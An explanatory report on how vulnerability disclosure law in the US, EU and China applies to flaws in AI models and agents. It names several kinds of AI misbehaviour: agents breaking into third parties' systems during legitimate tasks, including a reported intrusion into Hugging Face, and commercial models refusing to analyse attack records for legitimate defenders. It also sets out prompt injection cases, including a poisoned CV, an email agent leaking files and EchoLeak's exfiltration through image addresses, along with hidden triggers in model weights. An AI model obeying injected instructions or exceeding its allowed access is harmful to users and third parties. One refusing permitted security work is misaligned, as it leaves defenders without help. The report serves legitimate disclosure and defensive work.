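# How vulnerability disclosure law shapes the reporting of flaws in AI models and agents

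## AI flaws and the ways they are reported

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security weakness in a computer system, usually to the maker first, so that it can fix the weakness, and then to the public. Security researchers and software companies developed the customs for doing this over about three decades, and governments have since made parts of them law. These customs and laws now extend to AI models and agents (AI systems that take actions through tools such as email, a browser or a code terminal), but they suit some AI problems better than others. Some problems are ordinary software errors, some come from what a model learnt during training, and some involve no attacker. The duties of the person who finds a problem and the developer who receives the report depend on the kind of problem.

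### What can go wrong in an AI system

*Flaw* is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twelve AI reporting systems, defines it as conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before it has harmed anyone. For example, a recipe chatbot has a flaw if it suggests almond flour to a user who has just mentioned a nut allergy, even if the user notices the mistake and comes to no harm.

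Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, had earlier described a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, so what counts as a flaw depends on the developer's own account of its product. That account is easier to check against than an unwritten policy, but a developer who says little about its model then has few flaws to answer for. They also point out that everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, a difficulty that ordinary software mostly lacks. One junk email that gets past a spam filter is hardly worth reporting, but an easy, repeatable way of getting junk past the filter is. Many cases fall between these two, and for those a finder needs statistics rather than a screenshot.

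A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can exploit to break a system's security. For example, a chatbot's website has a vulnerability if it lets one customer open another's saved conversations. The usual test is whether the flaw threatens confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the system) or availability (the system keeps running). The almond flour example involves none of these threats. However, laws differ in which flaws they count as vulnerabilities.

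An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. The recipe chatbot's flaw leads to a minor incident when the host has to throw the cake away. Some legal duties begin when a developer learns of a weakness, and others begin only after an incident.

A *jailbreak* is input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its safeguards should refuse. For example, a pupil jailbreaks an AI homework tutor by persuading it to give answers it should withhold. How much a jailbreak matters depends partly on its breadth. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, classes a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works across many different requests, even on unrelated subjects. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses breadth as one of four measures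 in its draft scale of jailbreak severity.

Disputes over how broad a jailbreak is can have large consequences. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model in response to a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely. Anthropic described a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had only heard the evidence described, while the government stressed its source's credibility. The two sides still had not agreed on the jailbreak's severity when CNAS wrote about it. Anthropic has since returned the model to service.

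In *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in material an AI system reads make it act against its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system does. This works because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Databases once had a similar flaw, which engineers fixed by making the database treat supplied text strictly as data. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection so completely.

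*ACaM* (2026), which automatically searched AI agents for vulnerabilities, found prompt injection more often than any other flaw. The most severe findings, however, were older kinds of flaw that let outsiders run their own code or exposed passwords or keys. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), prompt injection succeeded less often as 2025 went on, but sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

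A *model weakness* lies in the trained weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. Suppose somebody slips doctored sentences into the training data of a translation model, and the model then mistranslates any sentence containing a certain made-up word. The code contains no error to correct. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that planting such a hidden trigger takes a few hundred malicious documents, and that defending against them takes far more work.

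People in the field use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complained that others keep using it to mean jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around the safeguards, whereas the user is often the victim of a prompt injection. However, according to the security company Pillar Security, two standard catalogues of AI attacks, OWASP's top ten and MITRE's ATLAS, list jailbreaking under prompt injection. The label matters to finders because most of the large developers exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which they accept security reports, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

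### How software disclosure developed

At first, knowledge of security holes stayed among insiders, who shared it through closed mailing lists and long academic papers, according to Rauch's *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999). The Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the young internet in 1988, showed the need for better organisation. In response, the US defence research agency DARPA formed the Computer Emergency Response Team, which *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*, a 1997 APRICOT conference slide, describes as a focal point for internet users' security concerns. The team became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC says in *Why We Wrote This Guide* that it has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities since its founding.

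Others favored *full disclosure*, which meant publishing the details of flaws openly. Bugtraq, a public mailing list started in 1993, was based on the theory that people can only improve security if they understand the problems. Full disclosure had many critics, who said that published details helped attackers, that overworked administrators could not keep up, and that finders should report privately to the vendor (the company that makes the product) or to a response team. Rauch, whose company ran Bugtraq, answered that honest finders are often not the first to discover a flaw, that attackers may have known about it for months, and that even a closely guarded report tends to leak before the patch is released.

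His evidence was weaker than his argument. He cited one episode, in which a hole in Microsoft's IIS web server left millions of machines open to attack but led to relatively few attacks after publication. He also thought open discussion had nearly eliminated buffer overruns, a type of memory error, but they went on causing serious trouble for decades. Still, his point about rediscovery has lasted and now appears in government guidance.

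*Coordinated disclosure* emerged as a compromise in this dispute. The finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. Rauch had already noticed that many Bugtraq contributors worked this way, so the two camps were closer in practice than their rhetoric suggested. In 2000 CERT/CC issued a policy of releasing vulnerability information to the public, a practice that O'Reilly's *CERT's Current Process* calls controversial. The prospect of publication gives a vendor a reason to fix a flaw quickly. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' patches.

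CERT/CC acts as a coordinator, a neutral body that passes a report to all affected developers and arranges publication. Its *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure* lists reasons to involve a coordinator, including an inexperienced finder, a large number of vendors, a dispute, and a threat to major infrastructure. CERT/CC holds that neither the finder nor the coordinator needs to wait indefinitely for a vendor that makes no progress, so a vendor cannot suppress a report simply by failing to act on it.

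The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue (CVE), which dates from 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, so that different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same one. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes the catalogue's data as a public good that must stay free. Standard schemes for naming products, classifying weaknesses and scoring severity followed in the mid-2000s. Cattell and colleagues found no comparable consensus on standards for the harms that models cause, and which AI flaws qualify for a CVE identifier is disputed.

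The other institution is the bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. The browser maker Netscape launched the first in 1995, and by the end of 2016 there were more than 600 public programmes, according to *The Bug Bounty Model* (Haddix, 2016). Bounties pay for work that researchers had often done for free. Many also come with a non-disclosure agreement, which may let the company that pays for a report decide whether anyone else hears of it.

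### What an embargo protects and what it costs

An *embargo* is the agreed period in which those who know of a flaw keep it from the public. It protects users between the flaw's discovery and its repair. If a researcher publishes a flaw on Monday and the patch arrives on Friday, attackers have four days to exploit it while users can do little to protect themselves.

CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* requires an embargo to have a definite end date, a few days to a few months away, and forbids using repeated extensions to delay publication indefinitely. Ninety days has become a common default length in the software industry. An embargo is an informal agreement that participants may decline or leave, whereas a non-disclosure agreement is a contract with penalties and may have no end date.

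An embargo can harm users who keep running a product without knowing it is unsafe. They might have switched off a feature or moved their files had someone told them. Secrecy also offers no protection from an attacker who has found the flaw independently. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, gives this danger as a reason against long embargoes and adds that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. Once there is evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, CERT/CC treats the embargo as effectively over and advises everyone involved to be ready to go public.

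An embargo assumes that a fix is coming and that somebody can make it. With AI, neither is certain. If David C is right about prompt injection, an embargo can give a developer time to close one route into one product, but not to solve the underlying problem. Experts disagree about how readily jailbreaks can be fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of a jailbreak, but they report that Google thinks such repairs take long-term work across several disciplines. The ordinary embargo of weeks or months suits jailbreaks well if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, but it would often expire before the flaw was fixed if Google is.

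When CERT/CC published a note on a flaw in classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories), it faced the question of who should fix it. Attackers can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights. The inventors of the method do not run the affected products, and no one has a list of the companies that do, so it is unclear whom a coordinator should tell. When many models share a flaw, there is reason to warn many developers, but each developer warned could leak it. For large cases, CERT/CC advises considering a shorter embargo. The number of reports is also becoming a problem. In July, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, described software maintainers as overwhelmed by disclosure at AI scale.

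### Three legal approaches and five cases

Governments have built on these customs in different ways. China requires developers to report vulnerabilities to the state. The European Union requires reports of exploited vulnerabilities and of serious incidents. The United States relies mainly on voluntary disclosure and on contracts, such as bug bounty terms. Five hypothetical cases show where these approaches differ.

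Case A is a universal jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, meaning one that runs on its developer's servers and that people use through a website or app. A researcher finds a piece of text that gets the chatbot to answer many kinds of request it should refuse. Nobody has broken into a computer. The developer can change its safeguards for every user at once, but the same text may also work on competitors' chatbots. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

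In case B, a stranger uses a prompt injection to steal a user's files. The stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to the user's email agent, which reads it during its normal work and sends back the files. This looks like a classic vulnerability because confidentiality is lost, but the cause lies partly in the model and partly in the product around it, whose designers let an agent that reads strangers' mail also send out private files. David C endorses the rule that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

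Case C is a hidden trigger in downloadable model weights. The model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then produces output its users would not want. The finder may be unable to tell whether the developer planted the trigger or an outsider introduced it by tampering with the training data. The developer can publish a clean version but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

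Case D is an ordinary code bug in software that connects agents to tools. A programmer left out a check, so an outsider can run commands on the machine where the software is installed. The model has little to do with the flaw. CERT/CC, the CVE catalogue and most disclosure law were created for this kind of problem. Cattell and colleagues point to existing CVE entries for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two software libraries that many developers use to build their models. Case D is a useful baseline for the other four cases.

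In Case E, an agent breaks into a third party's system with no attacker involved. Its operator gave it a legitimate task, and the agent got past another company's security while carrying it out. This clearly meets Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw, even though the agent's own software may contain nothing that an outsider could exploit. It is also an incident, because the break-in has happened. The victim is not a customer of the developer and may not know about the break-in. The agent's behaviour needs to be reported to its developer. The vulnerability in the other company's system is a separate thing to report, since anyone else who finds it can still exploit it.

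## Testing an AI system without breaking the law

A researcher can break the law by testing a system, even before finding a flaw. Under most computer crime laws, whether access is legal depends on permission, so someone who enters a company's system to warn the company may commit the same offence as a thief. Several governments have made exceptions for good-faith testing, but they wrote these with ordinary software in mind, and the exceptions do not cover some common ways of testing AI models.

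### Unauthorised access in the United States

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Companies can also sue under the Act if an intrusion costs them at least $5,000, and the cost of investigating it counts towards that sum.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate with his own valid login had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reasons. Someone exceeds authorised access only by going into files or areas that are off limits to them, which the Court compared to a gate that is either up or down. The ruling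 helps a jailbreak tester who types text into a chatbot through an ordinary account, but it helps much less if the text makes the chatbot reveal another customer's conversations. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put an area off limits or whether only a technical barrier can.

Agents make the question harder. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court must consider whether an AI agent breaks the CFAA by using a customer's Amazon login with the customer's permission, although Amazon forbids it. In an analysis that *Policy Pulse* summarised in July 2026, before the court had heard argument, the legal scholar Orin Kerr thinks an agent acting for an account holder stands in that person's place and so has authorisation. He concedes that existing precedent does not settle the case. It is also unclear whether researchers break the law when they test an agent by having it use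 their own login on a website that bans agents.

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has instructed federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against good-faith security researchers. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for a federal charge.

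The policy only describes how one department will use its discretion. State prosecutors can ignore it, companies can still sue, and a later attorney general can withdraw it. It also covers only security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers also test AI for inaccuracy, discrimination, toxicity and copyright infringement, and that existing protections may not cover that work. Someone who tests a recipe chatbot by asking about nut allergies hardly needs protection, because the test involves no intrusion. A study of discrimination that needs hundreds of invented customer accounts is riskier, and the researchers would struggle to describe it as a search for a security flaw.

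### Copyright law and AI safeguards

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who breaks a device's encryption to look for bugs can violate the section without copying anything for sale. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

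The DMCA's ban on circumventing access controls has an exemption for good-faith security research. Until 2021, a researcher who broke another law, such as the CFAA, also lost the exemption. GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) explains that this is no longer so, though the exemption still does not cover distributing circumvention tools. The researcher must have lawfully acquired the device or have the system owner's permission. Someone who takes apart a router they bought can easily meet that condition, but someone who tests a hosted chatbot is working on the developer's computers and needs the developer's permission.

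In the 2024 round, researchers therefore asked for a separate exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, which covers harmful or undesirable output such as biased, sexually explicit or infringing content. The Librarian refused. According to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, the Register of Copyrights accepted that such research matters but found that the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from section 1201 would not have removed them.

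The reasoning is more favourable to researchers than the refusal suggests. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register reasoned that opening a new account after a ban is not circumvention if the new login is valid, and that researchers can wait out rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send in a given time. The Register also reasoned that a model's safeguards do not control access in the legal sense, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets past them in normal use. The system processes a jailbreak prompt just as it processes any other prompt, so the tester has not removed or disabled anything.

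The Register of Copyrights thought that adding a string of seemingly random text to a request the model would otherwise refuse was the kind of jailbreak closest to traditional circumvention. But she found that even this may do no more to the safeguards than a cleverly worded question does. She also doubted claims based on fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the person doing it doesn't intend to, which suggests that the safeguards were never an effective lock.

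The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. It argued that a researcher does circumvent a technical measure by using a jailbreak to extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, from a model trained to keep them secret. It also found credible the academics who said that section 1201 had a chilling effect on their work. The Register wanted examples of research dropped because of the section and found none. Such examples are hard to find because abandoned projects leave few traces, but she fairly pointed out that nobody had shown a company using section 1201 to threaten this kind of research.

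The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the reasoning good news because a researcher threatened with legal action under section 1201 can now cite it. But it is an agency's opinion, which a court could reject. It also concerns AI supplied as an online service, so it offers little help to someone who breaks the encryption on a downloaded model. The Center thinks section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that has no security purpose.

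The next round began in June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, whose renewal was opposed. The security research exemption should therefore run until October 2030; *Policy Pulse* says it drew four renewal petitions. Renewal keeps the present wording, so it would not extend the exemption to testing for bias or toxicity. The Office has sorted requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later.

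### Terms of service and other contracts

Contracts are the more immediate risk for jailbreak testers. Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards or seek certain kinds of harmful output, and a jailbreak test involves doing both. The Register observed that what happens to someone who jailbreaks a model depends on how the platform interprets its terms. The platform can act on its interpretation without a court's approval.

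Two examples in the U.S. Copyright Office's record show how account suspensions affect research. Midjourney, an image generator, twice banned a researcher who was documenting what he called its plagiarism problem, then added a threat of legal action to its terms. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those too, and he got no refund. Another team left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main jailbreak study partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. Both still published, but the second team's results cover Ernie much less thoroughly than they cover its American rivals.

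A ban can also affect whether a researcher's access is authorised under the CFAA. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures no longer had authorisation once Facebook had sent it a letter ordering it to stop, even though Facebook users had agreed to let it into their accounts. So opening a new account after a ban may be safe under section 1201 but risky under the CFAA. A researcher who receives a ban or a warning letter would be safer stopping and asking for written permission.

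Developers can remove most of this uncertainty by giving permission in advance. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a template safe harbour for AI research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it builds on a 2022 version for traditional software, which many organisations had adopted. Such a promise is valuable because the owner's permission makes the access authorised. However, not all developers make such promises, not all of the promises cover jailbreaks, and a developer cannot give permission for another company if a test reaches that company's system.

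Safe harbours also tend to cover only anti-hacking law. In July 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ordered a security firm and a former Magnet Forensics contractor to take down published research on an iPhone flaw. Magnet alleged that the research drew on secrets the contractor had seen under contract, while the security firm maintained that the research was independent. The judge found that Magnet was likely to succeed on its trade-secret and contract claims. *Policy Pulse* pointed out that neither the Justice Department's policy nor the usual safe-harbour wording covers such claims. A researcher who has tested an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement and later studies the same developer's public model could face a similar suit.

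### Why state AI bills offer no safe harbour

US states have begun to regulate the most capable AI models, but these laws do little for testers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills from seven states, including four that had become law. None of the ten creates an offence for researchers or protects them, because the bills deal with the duties of large developers.

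Disclose.io worries that a Michigan bill could indirectly lead developers to refuse requests from legitimate security testers. The bill would require developers to plan for a cyberattack that a model conducts or assists, without distinguishing an attacker from a tester the system's owner has hired. It covers only disasters with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary test would cause nearly that much harm. But a developer cannot easily tell in advance which requests could contribute to such a disaster, so it may refuse anything that resembles hacking. Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference and that developers already refused such requests before legislators drafted such bills.

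There is good evidence that the refusals obstruct legitimate work. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the commercial models that Hugging Face's staff first tried refused to analyse records of the attack, according to *Policy Pulse*. The staff used a downloadable model instead. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack better than Michigan's bill does, because it counts access as a cyberattack only if it is unauthorised. But a Connecticut developer is still free to suspend an authorised tester's account.

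### Safe harbours in the European Union

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional access to information systems without right, at least in cases that are not minor. Each country defines the offence and its exceptions in its own law, so a test that is lawful in one member state may be a crime in another.

Belgium has one of the clearest protections. Under its 2024 cybersecurity law, researchers do not commit the relevant offences if they act without intent to harm or defraud and do no more than they need to verify the vulnerability. They must send a short notice to the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability, and a full one within 72 hours. Researchers who miss these deadlines could lose the protection. They also need the centre's agreement before publishing. Portugal adopted its own exemption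 in December 2025, and *Policy Pulse* reports that Latvia consulted on one in the summer of 2026.

Dutch law grants researchers no immunity, but prosecutors consider whether the researcher served a public interest, acted proportionately and could have used a less intrusive method. Good intentions did not protect a programmer in Germany, whom a court in Jülich fined €3,000 in 2024. He had found a password in a company's software, used it to open the company's database, and reported that the database exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of people. In Belgium his case would have depended on whether he needed to open the database to confirm the problem, and on how quickly he notified the authorities.

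NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, leaves these differences in place. It requires each member state to name a response team as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure and to let people report vulnerabilities to that team anonymously. The directive's preamble encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability. The preamble is not binding, so a country can comply with NIS2 and still prosecute someone who reports a flaw in good faith. Some countries have been slow to adopt even the binding parts. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for failing to put the directive fully into national law, according to *Policy Pulse*.

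The Belgian protection may not cover every flaw that AI researchers find, because it concerns vulnerabilities, which NIS2 defines as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection that steals files clearly fits that definition. A jailbreak that produces insults probably does not, and it is unclear whether one that produces working attack code does.

### Intrusion and official testing in China

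Article 285 of China's Criminal Law sets a prison term of up to three years for intruding into computer systems used for state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology. For other systems, the offence is taking data or gaining control by intrusion or other technical means, if the circumstances are serious. Under a 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecutor's office, controlling 20 computers or causing losses of 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) is serious enough. Article 286 punishes serious damage to a system's data or operation. Good-faith research is not a general defence to any of these offences.

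Finders who mean well can still be arrested, as an early case in China showed. In 2015 Yuan Wei found a security flaw in the dating site Jiayuan and reported it through WooYun, then China's best-known platform for reporting flaws. Jiayuan thanked WooYun and fixed the flaw, but later complained to the police that someone had taken user data. The police arrested Yuan in 2016, and WooYun went offline that July.

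China's 2021 Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (RMSV) encourage people to report vulnerabilities to the maker but give finders no immunity. They forbid anyone to collect, sell or publish vulnerability information illegally, or to release tools made to exploit vulnerabilities. They also restrict when finders may publish and whom they may tell abroad. So a researcher in China can test a system lawfully and still break the rules, for example by posting the code that demonstrates the flaw.

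Officially organised tests avoid most of these problems. The companies have agreed to the test, which gives researchers a defence against a charge of intrusion, and the organisers set the scope and provide a lawful place to send the results. In 2025 China's national response team, CNCERT, organised a test in which several hundred outside researchers examined 15 AI products and found 281 vulnerabilities. But the companies and officials choose the products, and a researcher who suspects a flaw in a model outside the test has no comparable protection.

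### Material that is illegal to possess

A tester can break the law just by possessing some kinds of output. The main example is child sexual abuse material, and many countries' laws cover synthetic images as well as photographs. Longpre and colleagues note that image and video generators are particularly prone to producing it, and that possessing it as evidence or attaching it to a report may be a crime. A researcher who saves such an image to prove that a safeguard failed could commit a much more serious offence than unauthorised access.

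Longpre and colleagues treat this as a strict liability offence, meaning that guilt does not depend on intent. US federal law is slightly less strict, because prosecutors must prove that the person knew what the material was. They need not prove a bad purpose, and the law makes no general exception for research. It offers a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. Emailing an image to the developer would forfeit that defence. Someone running a systematic test, which sets out to produce many such images, could not use it. A developer's safe harbour would not help either, because a company cannot waive criminal law.

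Few of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed give guidance on this. Google sends such reports through a separate channel for illegal content. The form Longpre and colleagues designed first asks whether the report involves such material and, if so, directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Independent researchers should leave this category out of their tests. Anyone who comes across such material by accident should stop, avoid copying or forwarding it, and get legal advice on how to report it.

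### Checks before testing

Most of these risks depend on choices that a researcher makes before sending the first prompt:

- **Ownership:** Whose computers will the test touch, including any outside service that an agent can reach?
- **Permission:** Has each owner agreed in writing, and does the agreement cover this product and this kind of flaw?
- **Data:** Can the test run entirely on the researcher's own accounts, with invented files?
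- **Contracts:** Do the terms of service, a job or an old non-disclosure agreement forbid the work or restrict its publication?
- **Place:** Which countries' laws apply, and does any protection there depend on a deadline?
- **Limits:** What result will be enough to prove the flaw, and what output must the test never produce?

In case A, the universal jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, a researcher in the United States who uses an ordinary account faces little risk under section 1201 and probably not much under the CFAA, but the terms of service are a bigger problem. The researcher should look for a programme that expressly permits jailbreak testing, because a general invitation to report security bugs often excludes it. Proving that the jailbreak is universal means trying many kinds of harmful request, so the researcher should choose them beforehand and leave out anything that is illegal to possess.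 Before trying the same text on a competitor's chatbot, the researcher should check that company's terms. In Belgium the researcher should not assume that the statutory protection covers a jailbreak, and in China an organised test is safer.

In case B, where a message with hidden instructions makes an email agent send out a user's files, the researcher's most important choice is the target. The researcher can set up two accounts, one as the stranger and one as the user, and put worthless, invented files in the user's account. Once a single file has arrived in the stranger's account, the researcher has proved the flaw and should stop. Sending the same message to a real person's agent would take private data without that person's consent, which could be a crime in all three jurisdictions whatever the motive. Even with invented files, the researcher needs to check two companies' rules, because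 the agent runs on the developer's servers and may fetch documents from another company's storage service. In Belgium, the 24-hour deadline for the first notice would start when the researcher discovered the potential vulnerability.

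## Deciding what kind of flaw it is

How a finder describes a flaw affects how the developer handles the report. A developer that quickly fixes a "data leak" may turn away a "jailbreak" or send it to a different team. The label also affects which legal duties apply. The finder therefore has to classify the flaw before reporting it, and the developer's staff who read incoming reports have to check the classification.

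### Whether AI flaws need their own category

People in the field disagree about whether AI flaws are a new kind of problem. Some hold that only the outcome matters, so a product that lets a stranger read a customer's files has a vulnerability, whether the stranger exploited a faulty database query or manipulated a language model with a prompt. Others want a separate category, because models follow patterns learned from data, can answer the same question differently each time, and are hard to patch. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), a study of how 264 AI companies handle vulnerability reports, sets out both positions.

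The argument for a separate category is mostly practical. According to the security company Zafran, conventional classification assumes a defect with a clear cause, steps to reproduce it, a list of affected versions and a vendor responsible for the fix. A model's failure may lack several of these. It may also be harder to repair. An engineer can correct a line of code and check that the bug is gone, but a developer may have to retrain a model without being sure that the retraining worked. OpenAI has argued that model safety issues suit bug bounties poorly because nobody can fix them directly, one by one.

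However, ordinary software is also too complex to make completely secure, as Piao and colleagues point out, and the industry has long sold products first and repaired them later. On the outcome view, the difference is that people now expect a product to prevent more harm. For example, many people expect a chatbot to refuse to write an abusive letter, though they wouldn't expect a spell-checker to refuse to correct one.

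Company policies give the outcome view some support. When policies described an AI flaw by the security goal it breaks, such as keeping customers' data apart, they accepted it 91% of the time, but only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two groups contain different flaws, so the companies may have been judging the flaws themselves rather than their descriptions. What a company will accept may also differ from what endangers people.

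The outcome view works well for two of the five cases. In case D, the ordinary code bug in software that connects agents to tools, everyone agrees there is a vulnerability. In case B, where hidden instructions make an email agent send out a user's files, the user has lost private data, and the language model's involvement makes no difference to them. The repair may be harder than a database fix, but that is no reason to treat the report as less urgent.

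In case C, whether the hidden trigger in downloadable weights is a security flaw depends on what the trigger does. If it makes a coding model write insecure software, it endangers everyone who runs that software. If it makes a chatbot insult people, it probably doesn't compromise anyone's security, although the developer should still want to know how the trigger got into the weights.

The outcome view fits the other two cases poorly. In case A, the universal jailbreak, the user is working in their own account and nobody's data leaks, so on a strict reading there is no vulnerability. Yet if the chatbot then writes working attack software, it puts at risk strangers who may never have used the chatbot. In case E, an agent breaks into another company's system, but no attacker has exploited the agent. The victim's system has a vulnerability and the break-in is an incident, but neither label describes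 the agent's behaviour, which its developer needs to correct.

A sensible rule is to judge AI flaws by the same security test as other flaws, and to keep a separate category for dangerous behaviour that falls outside that test. The randomness of models affects how a finder proves a flaw and how a developer repairs it, but it doesn't need to affect how the flaw is classified.

### Questions for sorting a report

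The most useful first question is whose security the flaw breaks. A travel chatbot has a vulnerability if it shows a user a stranger's bookings, but not if it shows the user their own. One reason Google gives for excluding jailbreaks from its security programme is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The answer can depend on the developer's policy. Anthropic does not treat getting Claude to reveal its system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, because it publishes those prompts. A company that had put a password in its system prompt would need to take the same trick seriously.

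The intake team then needs to know whether the result can be reproduced. Five companies in the study by Piao and colleagues gave poor reproducibility as a reason to exclude AI flaws. A finder can avoid much of this argument by recording the model version, the date, the settings, the exact input, the number of attempts, and how many succeeded. A flaw with a low success rate can still do harm. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and software can make ten attempts in seconds.

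The next step is to decide whether the fault lies in the model, the product built around it or a connected tool. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the vulnerability catalogue, heard from its AI working group that most issues arise in applications rather than models. One way to check is to imagine replacing the model with a better one. In case D, outsiders could still run commands because of the missing check, so the fault lies in the connecting software. In case B, a better model might ignore the hidden instructions, but a safer product design would also have stopped the theft. The product's maker should get that report first, and the model's developer may need it too. Finders often can't tell which company's model a product uses, so Piao and colleagues recommend that product makers either forward such reports or say whose model they use.

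Where a fault lies helps show whether other systems share it. A bug in a widely used software library affects every product that includes it. But a jailbreak can carry over between models that share no code, and the finder can learn this only by testing them.

The last question is whether harm has already occurred. If the finder stole only invented files from a test account, there is a vulnerability but no incident. If the developer's records show that someone used the same method on a customer last month, there is also an incident, and the developer may face a legal deadline. One report can therefore need several labels, as case E does.

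### CVE identifiers and EchoLeak

Organisations called CVE numbering authorities assign CVE identifiers, and many are software makers covering their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, include the usual test of whether a flaw harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Their definition of a vulnerability also covers conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a security policy. Under the rules, an authority must not accept or refuse a flaw solely because it involves AI.

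Prompt injection can clearly qualify as a security vulnerability. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers at Aim Labs had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. The attacker first emailed an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for a person, which got them past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own files. The instructions made it put confidential information from those files into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image through a trusted Microsoft service, and in doing so sent the information to the attacker.

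The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported no sign that anyone had used the attack against them. EchoLeak is close to case B and shows why the outcome matters to the label. The flaw received an identifier because it could let an attacker steal a company's files, and a filter bypass alone would probably not have received one.

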